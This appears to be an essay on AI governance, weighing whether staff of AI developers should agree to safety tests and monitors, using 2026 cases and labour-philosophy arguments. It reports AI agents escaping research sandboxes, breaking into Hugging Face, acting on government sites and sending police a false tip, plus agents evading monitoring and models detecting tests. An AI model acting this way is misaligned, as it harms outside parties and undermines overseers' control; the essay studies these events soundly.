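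OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It included evaluations because testing a dangerous model can cause harm if the containment is faulty. The public learned of the pause on 25 September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

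During the pause, teams of OpenAI's own agents tried to break out of its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training without internet access on 1 October, by its count 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). By comparison, French law normally gives a staff committee a month to give its opinion on a new monitor.

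There is no public sign that OpenAI sought its employees' agreement to any of these pauses, and American law did not require it to. It is also unclear whether Altman decided alone or the Foundation's safety committee took part. The pauses show that management can interrupt the company's most valuable work within days. But management could also end a pause too early, because OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged for itself when it had met them.

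Within days of the September pause, OpenAI announced a separate decision to cancel a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi reports that Altman described the cancellation as part of the "normal course" of business and that OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base. The researchers whose concerns led to the cancellation had no veto, but they had test results that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, could cite in public. OpenAI was also already selling a predecessor less than a month old, which probably made the decision easier.

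### Safety cases, stage reviews and the agent monitor

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. By November, every research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

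But a safety case depends on its assumptions. OpenAI already had one for the run that went wrong in September, which assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it.

OpenAI now requires reviews between stages, and these apply different tests as a model gains access to more people and systems. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. Before employees may use the model for practical work, and again before customers get it, reviewers consider whether the combined protections suit its abilities and wider access. The review before employee use extends measure A, the compulsory test before release, to internal use. The safety case for each job matters more for incidents in the research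 stage, like those of July and September.

OpenAI also changed how it stops research jobs. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks these jobs and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job receives an identification number when a researcher starts it, and the system checks that number whenever the job asks a model for output. A researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't published how often anyone has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether staff feel free to halt a colleague's expensive experiment.

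The agent monitor is the closest real example of measure B. It covers employees' use of Codex and frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. One layer checks a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, a second uses other models to examine its reasoning and tool use, and a third can investigate the full transcript and alert a person. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through the expanded system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face (Business Today).

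That result strongly supports having the monitor, though a replay can't show how a person would have responded to the alert. There is no public evidence that OpenAI asked employees about the monitor's terms before extending it to their Codex sessions.

### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already restricted access for some of them, and extended the cutoff to the rest after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some run by government agencies (Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The company considered the real-world effects minimal. Philadelphia's police department, which had received a false tip from a model, objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

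Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. It said internet access would stay off until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. It also planned to keep reviewing transcripts from employees' use of agents.

Like OpenAI's pause, this was a safety measure that reduced safety testing. Tests on an offline copy of the web cannot show everything a model would do on live sites, where forms go to real recipients. The company told the White House and the affected agencies, but it is not publicly known whether it consulted the staff who ran the evaluations, who were well placed to say which tests lose their value offline.

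### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI developers to slow down and proposed, as a first step, that they bring outside evaluators into their offices. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Both chief executives publicly committed their companies before either had settled the terms with the evaluators.

OpenAI had already tried a limited version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers found ways for agents to avoid monitoring, and OpenAI said it had since patched them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what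 OpenAI had redacted from it (Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

The later arrangements allow more openness. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working inside the company, and OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
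|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Whatever each agreed assessment needs, including some unreleased models |
| Main limits | No customer data or legally privileged material, and usually no details of model architecture | No internal Slack; each assessor works on a set topic |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
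| Challenging redactions | METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves employees in advance and must know before others have a substantive conversation |

#### METR at Anthropic

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, but METR's access is the exception there. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs permission to publish.

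Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Unlike a bank, which can't choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR. The company says it looks for evaluators who own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially.

In November METR published its conclusion that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. In a separate assessment that month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

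This is better evidence of METR's independence than any clause in its agreement. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate too. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. A few days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

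#### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements are shorter and narrower. Apollo has six people and four months to judge whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study misaligned behaviour in a single large training run and can set its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement to look at monitoring more broadly. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi likens to contract work.

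Critics compare these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

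OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also said the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord calls for independent assessment but doesn't require employee-level access, so OpenAI could keep that commitment and still fall short of what Altman promised.

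The rules on employees' statements could matter most when someone has skipped or stopped a test. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ended an evaluation early. To publish this, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof, such as test records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Requiring attestation or proof guards against publishing a rumour or one person's misunderstanding. But an engineer who isn't on the approved list can't tell Apollo about the test without OpenAI's knowledge, and might reasonably decide not to.

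According to thezvi, none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but its first assignment did not include this. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model.

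## Cases in which employees sought a say

OpenAI's employees brought Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave. Staff at AI developers have also used petitions, resignations, leaks and a union drive to influence decisions they had no formal part in. Most of these efforts were about who may use the technology, how fast companies should develop it, or whether employees may speak about its dangers, and few concerned a particular safety evaluation or monitor.

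### Project Maven and the "right to warn" letter

In 2017 Google took a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance but allowed other military work.

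Google dropped the promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. It needed nobody's agreement because the promise was only company policy. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that current and former staff blame cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry for weakening their bargaining power.

The early disputes at OpenAI were about safety work and the freedom to criticise the company. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. Journalists then revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements banned departing employees from disparaging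 the company and put at risk the shares of those who refused to sign. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the ban.

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They asked AI companies to:

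- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed

The letter called for protecting people who report danger, but not for giving employees a role in ordering or approving tests. California's SB 53 later made some of that protection law.

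### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Google's withdrawal of its weapons pledge in February 2025 also started a union drive among DeepMind's staff in Britain, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. The drive became public in May 2026. A week earlier, Google had agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and more than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against the deal.

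That month the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 staff tied to DeepMind's London office. The CWU said 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted for the bid. Only existing CWU members could vote, so several headlines were misleading in saying that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. Reports of the vote did not say how many members the CWU had there. If it had 100 and all of them voted, 98% would be about a tenth of the staff. Google pointed out that its employees as a whole had not voted.

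A ballot of all staff can go against union recognition. In November 2026, British staff at Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union, on a turnout of 93.2% (Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026)). Rockstar is not an AI developer, but it also employs skilled technical workers in Britain.

#### What the campaign wants

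Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the DeepMind staff's demands. They want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics oversight body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

The first two demands concern military use. The other two arose from the same dispute but could apply more widely. An ethics body with a broad enough remit could review the results of the compulsory pre-release test (measure A) and object to a launch. A right to refuse might protect an engineer who would not help release a model that had failed its tests, although the organisers have mostly described it as a way to avoid work on automated killing and surveillance. The demands do not include more testing for dangerous abilities, and there is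 no mention of monitoring coding agents or access to model weights.

Some of the people involved want a part in release decisions. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees might regain influence through a seat in the company's ethics review, AI review or deployment decisions, "or even on the Alphabet board". In a November email to colleagues, the organisers wrote that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed".

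#### From refusal to a formal application

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service (Acas), a public body that mediates in workplace disputes. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions had asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, the only subjects they can insist on under the statutory procedure. The formal request therefore left out all the issues that had drawn news coverage to the campaign.

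DeepMind told staff by email that the talks could lead within months to a vote open to all eligible employees, and that joining a union would not affect how the company treated them (tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*). At the time, a DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin was pursuing a legal claim against Google, saying the company had unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for the Israeli government. Google disputes the claim.

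The talks did not produce an agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said that management had "refused to come to the table" and left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as box-ticking. Google DeepMind's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, said the company had acted in good faith and listened to those who wanted a union and those who didn't. The meetings were private, so outsiders can't tell which description is fairer.

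*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed that autumn to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Access lets a union look for members, but it doesn't oblige the employer to negotiate with it.

On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which must decide whether they have enough support to trigger a ballot. As of 1 December there was no public decision or date for a vote, though the organisers expected a vote in the coming months. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number of staff the unions would represent at 1,200. It reports that the unions need more votes for recognition than against, and that the organisers hope more than half the office will vote.

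Employees told Steinhorn that management argues the law limits a union to those three subjects and gives it no say over which contracts staff work on. Google could still agree to discuss other subjects. Union recognition at Rockstar would have brought consultation on layoffs and the introduction of AI, as well as bargaining over pay.

DeepMind's staff could also press for more by threatening to leave or to stop working. In May they were considering "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini. Steinhorn argues in her newsletter that DeepMind can't easily replace its researchers and that it worries about losing them. The newsletter belongs to The Worker Agency, a firm that runs advocacy campaigns, so her account may be optimistic about the union's chances.

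She also describes a researcher who seems to have influenced DeepMind without a union. Sofia Liguori, who resigned over the company's military work, published her employment contract, which banned her from disparaging DeepMind for life. DeepMind is now looking at amending such contracts. Amending them may matter more for safety evaluations than the campaign's demands, because a lifelong ban on criticism could deter a former employee from disclosing that the company had skipped a test.

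### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which OpenAI had allowed to examine the incident.

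OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that but did not explain how, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

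The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak said the company told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that it gave him no examples and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property, and the three researchers said in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

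OpenAI has not disclosed what information each researcher mishandled, who received it, which rule they broke or whether all three did the same thing. Its silence is weak evidence for either side. Even thezvi, who is openly sceptical of OpenAI's explanation, accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons for its silence. But OpenAI gave a similar explanation in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner says this was a pretext and that the company dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board.

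#### Unclear rules on talking to evaluators

The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, urging the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI says its policies are clear.

A rule against sending out confidential files is easy to understand, but it doesn't cover how fully an engineer should answer when an evaluator asks why a monitor failed. The engineer can stay safe by saying less, which leaves the evaluator less informed. Wang wrote that the message to those still at OpenAI was that they could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups. If colleagues believed her, the dismissals could have weakened outside evaluation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

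SB 53 does not protect disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR, but it might protect Korbak's internal warnings if they met its definition of a danger and he could show that they contributed to his dismissal.

The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI told staff that it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. Korbak had feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. The list of approved employees in Apollo's agreement reduces guesswork, but it also gives management more control over who speaks.

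### Petitions and anonymous warnings

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of nearly a dozen companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research. They didn't call for an immediate pause or ask their own employers to do anything.

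Company leaders also supported the appeal. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab signed it, and Anthropic endorsed it publicly (Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). The signatories said they turned to the government because competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone. Some also wanted their employers to act. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

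An early version listed 1,171 signatories. Wang later put the total at 1,386, which she guessed was 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading labs. That is a large share for a public statement on such a subject. Her guess suggests a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The people who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement, or preferred not to sign publicly.

The news site Axios went further on 24 November, reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It cited more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Accounts from that many people with direct knowledge are good evidence of a serious argument inside the companies, but they don't show how many of several thousand colleagues agree. Axios did not name its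 sources, so readers also can't tell how many work on safety.

Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the report contained no direct response from executives to that concern, and quotes a member of Congress who wanted the public to hear from these employees directly.

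### Tracking software at xAI and Meta

Employees have been much less welcoming when the company monitors them. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told the tutors who train its chatbot, Grok, to install Hubstaff, which can record the websites and applications they use and their mouse and keyboard activity. xAI said the software was mainly for productivity, to give it a clearer view of the tutors' daily work. Some tutors would have had to install it on their own computers, but after the reporters asked for comment, xAI let workers who had requested a company laptop wait to install it until the laptop arrived. There is no public sign that xAI had consulted the tutors first.

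In April 2026, Meta began tracking its permanent American staff with software called the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of approved work applications and took occasional screenshots. Less secure workers were already familiar with such tracking. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* points out that people who label data and rate models for Meta and other companies work under similar surveillance.

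Meta wanted the recordings as training data to teach its agents how people use menus and keyboard shortcuts, and said it would not use them to judge anyone's performance. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* reports that the most popular comment under the announcement asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered that employees could not opt out on a company laptop.

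Meta said its employee-tracking programme had gone through "several layers of risk review", but there is no public sign that it asked staff beforehand. Employees objected that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and private messages. In the weeks before Meta cut about a tenth of its workforce, many also feared that they were training their own replacements. Flyers at Meta's offices pointed colleagues to a petition and cited the National Labor Relations Act, and some employees quietly put off installing the software (Mint's *What is mouse-tracking software that has fumed Meta employees in US*). IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme* reports that one employee analysed the software's log files and concluded that it also recorded clipboard contents and changes to code, which management disputed.

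By June, more than 1,500 people had signed the petition. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for an exemption (Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*). The petition eventually drew more than 1,800 signatures. That was about 2% of Meta's workforce before the layoffs, but a larger share of the American staff the software covered. The organisers rejected the concessions and demanded that Meta scrap the programme.

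In late June, an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the recordings, which included private conversations, and Meta switched the software off within hours. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that it was still off two months later, and that Meta intended to make it optional if it returned. William Fitzgerald, who founded The Worker Agency, called the campaign "a historic win". The petition probably led to the pauses and exemptions, and may have made it harder for Meta to restart the programme as before, but the timing suggests that the exposure of the recordings did more to end it.

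NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* adds that a cybersecurity engineer had earlier asked how Meta would protect the data, and that Bosworth had replied that it was "tightly controlled". Proper consultation might have forced Meta to test that claim before collecting any data. Measure B, the monitor on coding agents, raises the same question because it also creates a store of employees' messages and work that someone could leave unsecured.

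### Whether staff have resisted safety evaluations

There is no well-known public case in which employees of an AI developer campaigned against a compulsory safety test. Employees who have complained about testing have usually wanted more of it or more time for it, as OpenAI staff did after the rushed tests of GPT-4o in 2024.

This view is probably less widespread than it appears from the public record. A researcher who thinks a test is slow or useless can complain to a manager who is trying to meet the same launch date, instead of petitioning. OpenAI's employees also had a financial reason to back Altman in November 2023, because his dismissal threatened a planned deal that would have let them sell some of their shares. Employees who support testing in general might react similarly if an evaluation threatened the whole company.

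The xAI and Meta staff who objected to monitoring were resisting software that measured productivity or collected training data. There is no known public dispute of this kind over a safety monitor on coding agents or a security log of access to weights. The nearest evidence is the opt-outs from Anthropic's agent monitor, which the company explained partly by citing users' privacy. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers wanted the company to protect its ability to monitor models. Many engineers would plausibly accept measure B for the same reason, provided that managers didn't use it to watch them.

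Hardly any of these employees asked for a right to approve safety measures. They wanted management to test more, slow down, drop a contract or stop recording them, and most would presumably have been satisfied if it had agreed. The main exception is DeepMind's organisers, who want a lasting role in decisions about how the company develops and deploys AI.

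## Arguments for and against requiring employees' agreement

Political philosophers disagree about whether employees have a right to the kind of role DeepMind's organisers want. They mostly discuss ordinary employers, such as shops and factories. An AI developer is a harder case because a bad decision about a model could hurt many people who neither work for the company nor own shares in it.

### The case for letting management decide

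Suppose a developer's staff could vote on measure A, the compulsory test before release, and 60% rejected it because a competitor was about to launch. If the untested model turned out to be dangerous, most of the harm would fall on people who had no vote. It is hard to see why a majority of the staff should be able to expose them to that risk.

A ballot would also take days, which is far too slow for an incident like OpenAI's in September 2026. That is a reason to let management act alone in an emergency, but not to let it still set a monitor's terms alone six months later. Secrecy is a similarly limited reason, since management could explain the alert rules in measure C, the log of access to model weights, to a few elected representatives in confidence.

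A better argument against a veto is that it weakens accountability. If a chief executive needs a staff committee's agreement and the resulting monitor misses an escape, each can blame the other. Consultation avoids this because management still makes the decision. It may even make executives more accountable, since a regulator or court can use a written warning they ignored as evidence.

### Staff who hold shares

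Employees may also profit from a quick release. OpenAI's staff "held valuable equity" in a company worth more than $80 billion when they helped to restore Sam Altman in 2023 (Time, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*). The sums have since grown. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Palazzolo expected many of its employees to become millionaires (*Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*).

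An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a failed test delayed a model and the share price fell by 10%. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) describes senior engineering jobs with base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, so the loss would be more than a year's base salary for those jobs. The engineer might still vote for the test, but the public would be relying on them to vote against their own financial interest.

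Anthropic's leaders seem to share the worry. *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Mills, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question is a weak filter because anyone who wants the job can guess the right answer.

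Giving up money is better evidence of someone's motives. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety in September 2026, two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity*, that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A financial interest makes people's judgement less trustworthy, but it doesn't determine what they think, since many of the employees who doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models presumably hold shares.

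Executives have the same conflict of interest, usually on a larger scale. Fore cites a pre-listing estimate that Amodei was worth $15.5 billion, although he has pledged to give most of his wealth away. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that the company now faces shareholder pressure to make profits. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He may well mean it, but anyone who distrusts a staff vote because employees own shares should also distrust a chief executive who decides alone. The conflict of interest is a reason to give the final decision on a release to people with no financial stake in it.

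Shares may have the opposite effect on staff monitoring. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that employees who own equity have a motive to watch each other, which makes monitoring easier and more common (Cowen (2015), in *Tanner lecture comment*). Someone who steals model weights reduces the value of every colleague's shares, so the engineer with $5 million at stake has a financial reason to accept measure C, and perhaps to resist measure A.

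### Whether a company is like a government

Cowen was replying to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in 2015 that most American workers live under "private government". She meant that employers can give orders and punish disobedience while treating their decisions as none of the workers' business. She accepts that large companies need managers with open-ended authority, because nobody can write a contract that covers every task in advance. But she objects that efficiency doesn't explain why this authority should be unaccountable or extend to workers' private lives.

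Anderson discusses four protections: the right to leave, fair procedures, basic legal rights and a voice in how the workplace is run. She thinks nothing can adequately replace a voice, because legal rights set only a minimum and cannot fit every workplace. Measure B, the monitor on coding agents, would be a clear example of private government if managers could use the transcripts for anything and employees could not challenge them. Published limits on how the transcripts are used and a right of reply would make the measure much less arbitrary, even if nobody had voted for it.

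Her argument applies less well to AI researchers than to most workers, because she excludes the small elite who can dictate their own terms, and some star researchers belong to that elite. The tutors xAI told to install tracking software are much closer to the people she has in mind.

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras goes further than Anderson. *Democratizing the Corporation* (Ferreras 2023) describes a firm as a political entity with two kinds of investor, those who put in capital and those who put in labour. Its decisions also affect customers and neighbours, but its rules govern only workers. She proposes giving capital and labour a chamber each, like the two houses of a parliament. In a diagram she drew for a conference (Ferreras 2022), each chamber decides by majority and can veto the other. The economist Marc Fleurbaey, who is sympathetic to the idea, warns in *Workplace Democracy,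 the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* that the two sides could deadlock. A deadlock over whether to contain a dangerous model could be a disaster.

*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (Landemore and Ferreras 2016) defends the comparison between firms and states against six objections, including those based on workers' freedom to leave and shareholders' property rights.

#### Freedom to leave

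Cowen worries little about employers' power when workers can easily leave, as researchers whom several companies want to hire often can. Anderson answers that a dictatorship is still a dictatorship if its citizens may emigrate. Leaving can also mean losing money for someone with unvested shares, and a researcher who leaves one developer over measure B may find a similar monitor at the next. Still, the ability to leave gives researchers some influence over employers who want to keep them. The public has no comparable influence, because people cannot avoid the effects of a dangerous model by leaving a company.

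#### Owners' rights

Investors provide the money, so perhaps they and the managers they choose should decide how to use it. Ferreras replies that shareholders own shares, while the corporation is a separate legal entity that nobody owns. She is right about the law, but her point doesn't show that workers should govern the firm. In *Firms, States, and Democracy*, González-Ricoy (2014) tests the argument from ownership by comparing firms with states. Most people would reject a rule that only landowners could vote, so a defender of owners' rights has to explain why a company is different.

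Even if ownership gives management some authority over employees, that authority has limits. Owning a company does not obviously include a right to read its engineers' private messages, and it certainly doesn't include a right to endanger strangers. Owners' rights are therefore a poor basis for management's authority over safety, and protecting the public is a much better one.

#### Efficiency

Cowen argues that employers need discretion because contracts cannot list every kind of misbehaviour, and that the abuses are few compared with the gains to workers and customers. He also cites a 2002 study estimating that employees' seats on German company boards reduced shareholder value by about 26%. Even if that estimate is right, it concerns board seats, so it is poor evidence about the harm from letting employees negotiate who may read their agent sessions.

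### What management may lose by deciding alone

The engineers who build a test often know how it could fail. Coxon told Mills that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. An executive who orders a test without asking the evaluators about this might get a reassuring score that means very little. The old objection that employees lack the expertise to run a company is therefore weak for evaluations. But a recruiter or an accountant may know nothing about weapons tests, so the evaluators' expertise is a reason to listen to them but doesn't justify giving the whole workforce a veto.

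Employees can also get round rules they resent, and programmers are clearly better placed than most workers to avoid monitoring. An engineer who dislikes measure B could paste code into a personal account with another company's agent, where the employer would see nothing. Experiments in other workplaces have examined how fairness affects people's reactions to monitoring.

Employees are also hard to replace. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes the early successes of AI workers' campaigns to a shared culture and the bargaining power that comes from scarce skills. It cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might be harmful, compared with 5% of all tech workers. This influence can fade. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) reports some evidence that large AI companies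 have since taken on more military work with less resistance from staff. Management might therefore win a dispute over monitoring but still lose people it needs to run the tests.

A company could also use safety as a pretext. It could introduce measure B to catch rogue agents and then search the transcripts for employees who had talked to journalists. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because the company could refuse to discuss the monitor on security grounds. One of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believes his warnings were the real reason for his dismissal, but the company denies this. A binding ban on using the logs to find critics would protect safety as well as employees' privacy, because critics are often the people who report skipped tests.

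### Whether to test and how to monitor

A developer has to decide whether to evaluate its models and how to monitor people while doing so. Many of the arguments above apply to only one of these decisions. Ferreras's distinction between people a company governs and people it merely affects helps separate the two, although she would give workers a say in both. A rule about who may read an engineer's messages governs the engineer, whereas releasing a model without testing it mainly affects outsiders. So a staff veto over measure A is very hard to defend, while a veto over the terms of measures B and C is reasonable.

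Employees would need a veto, not just consultation, because management can withdraw a promise it made alone, as Google did with its weapons pledge. Engineers have more reason to trust a rule against using the transcripts in disciplinary cases if the company cannot change it without employees' consent.

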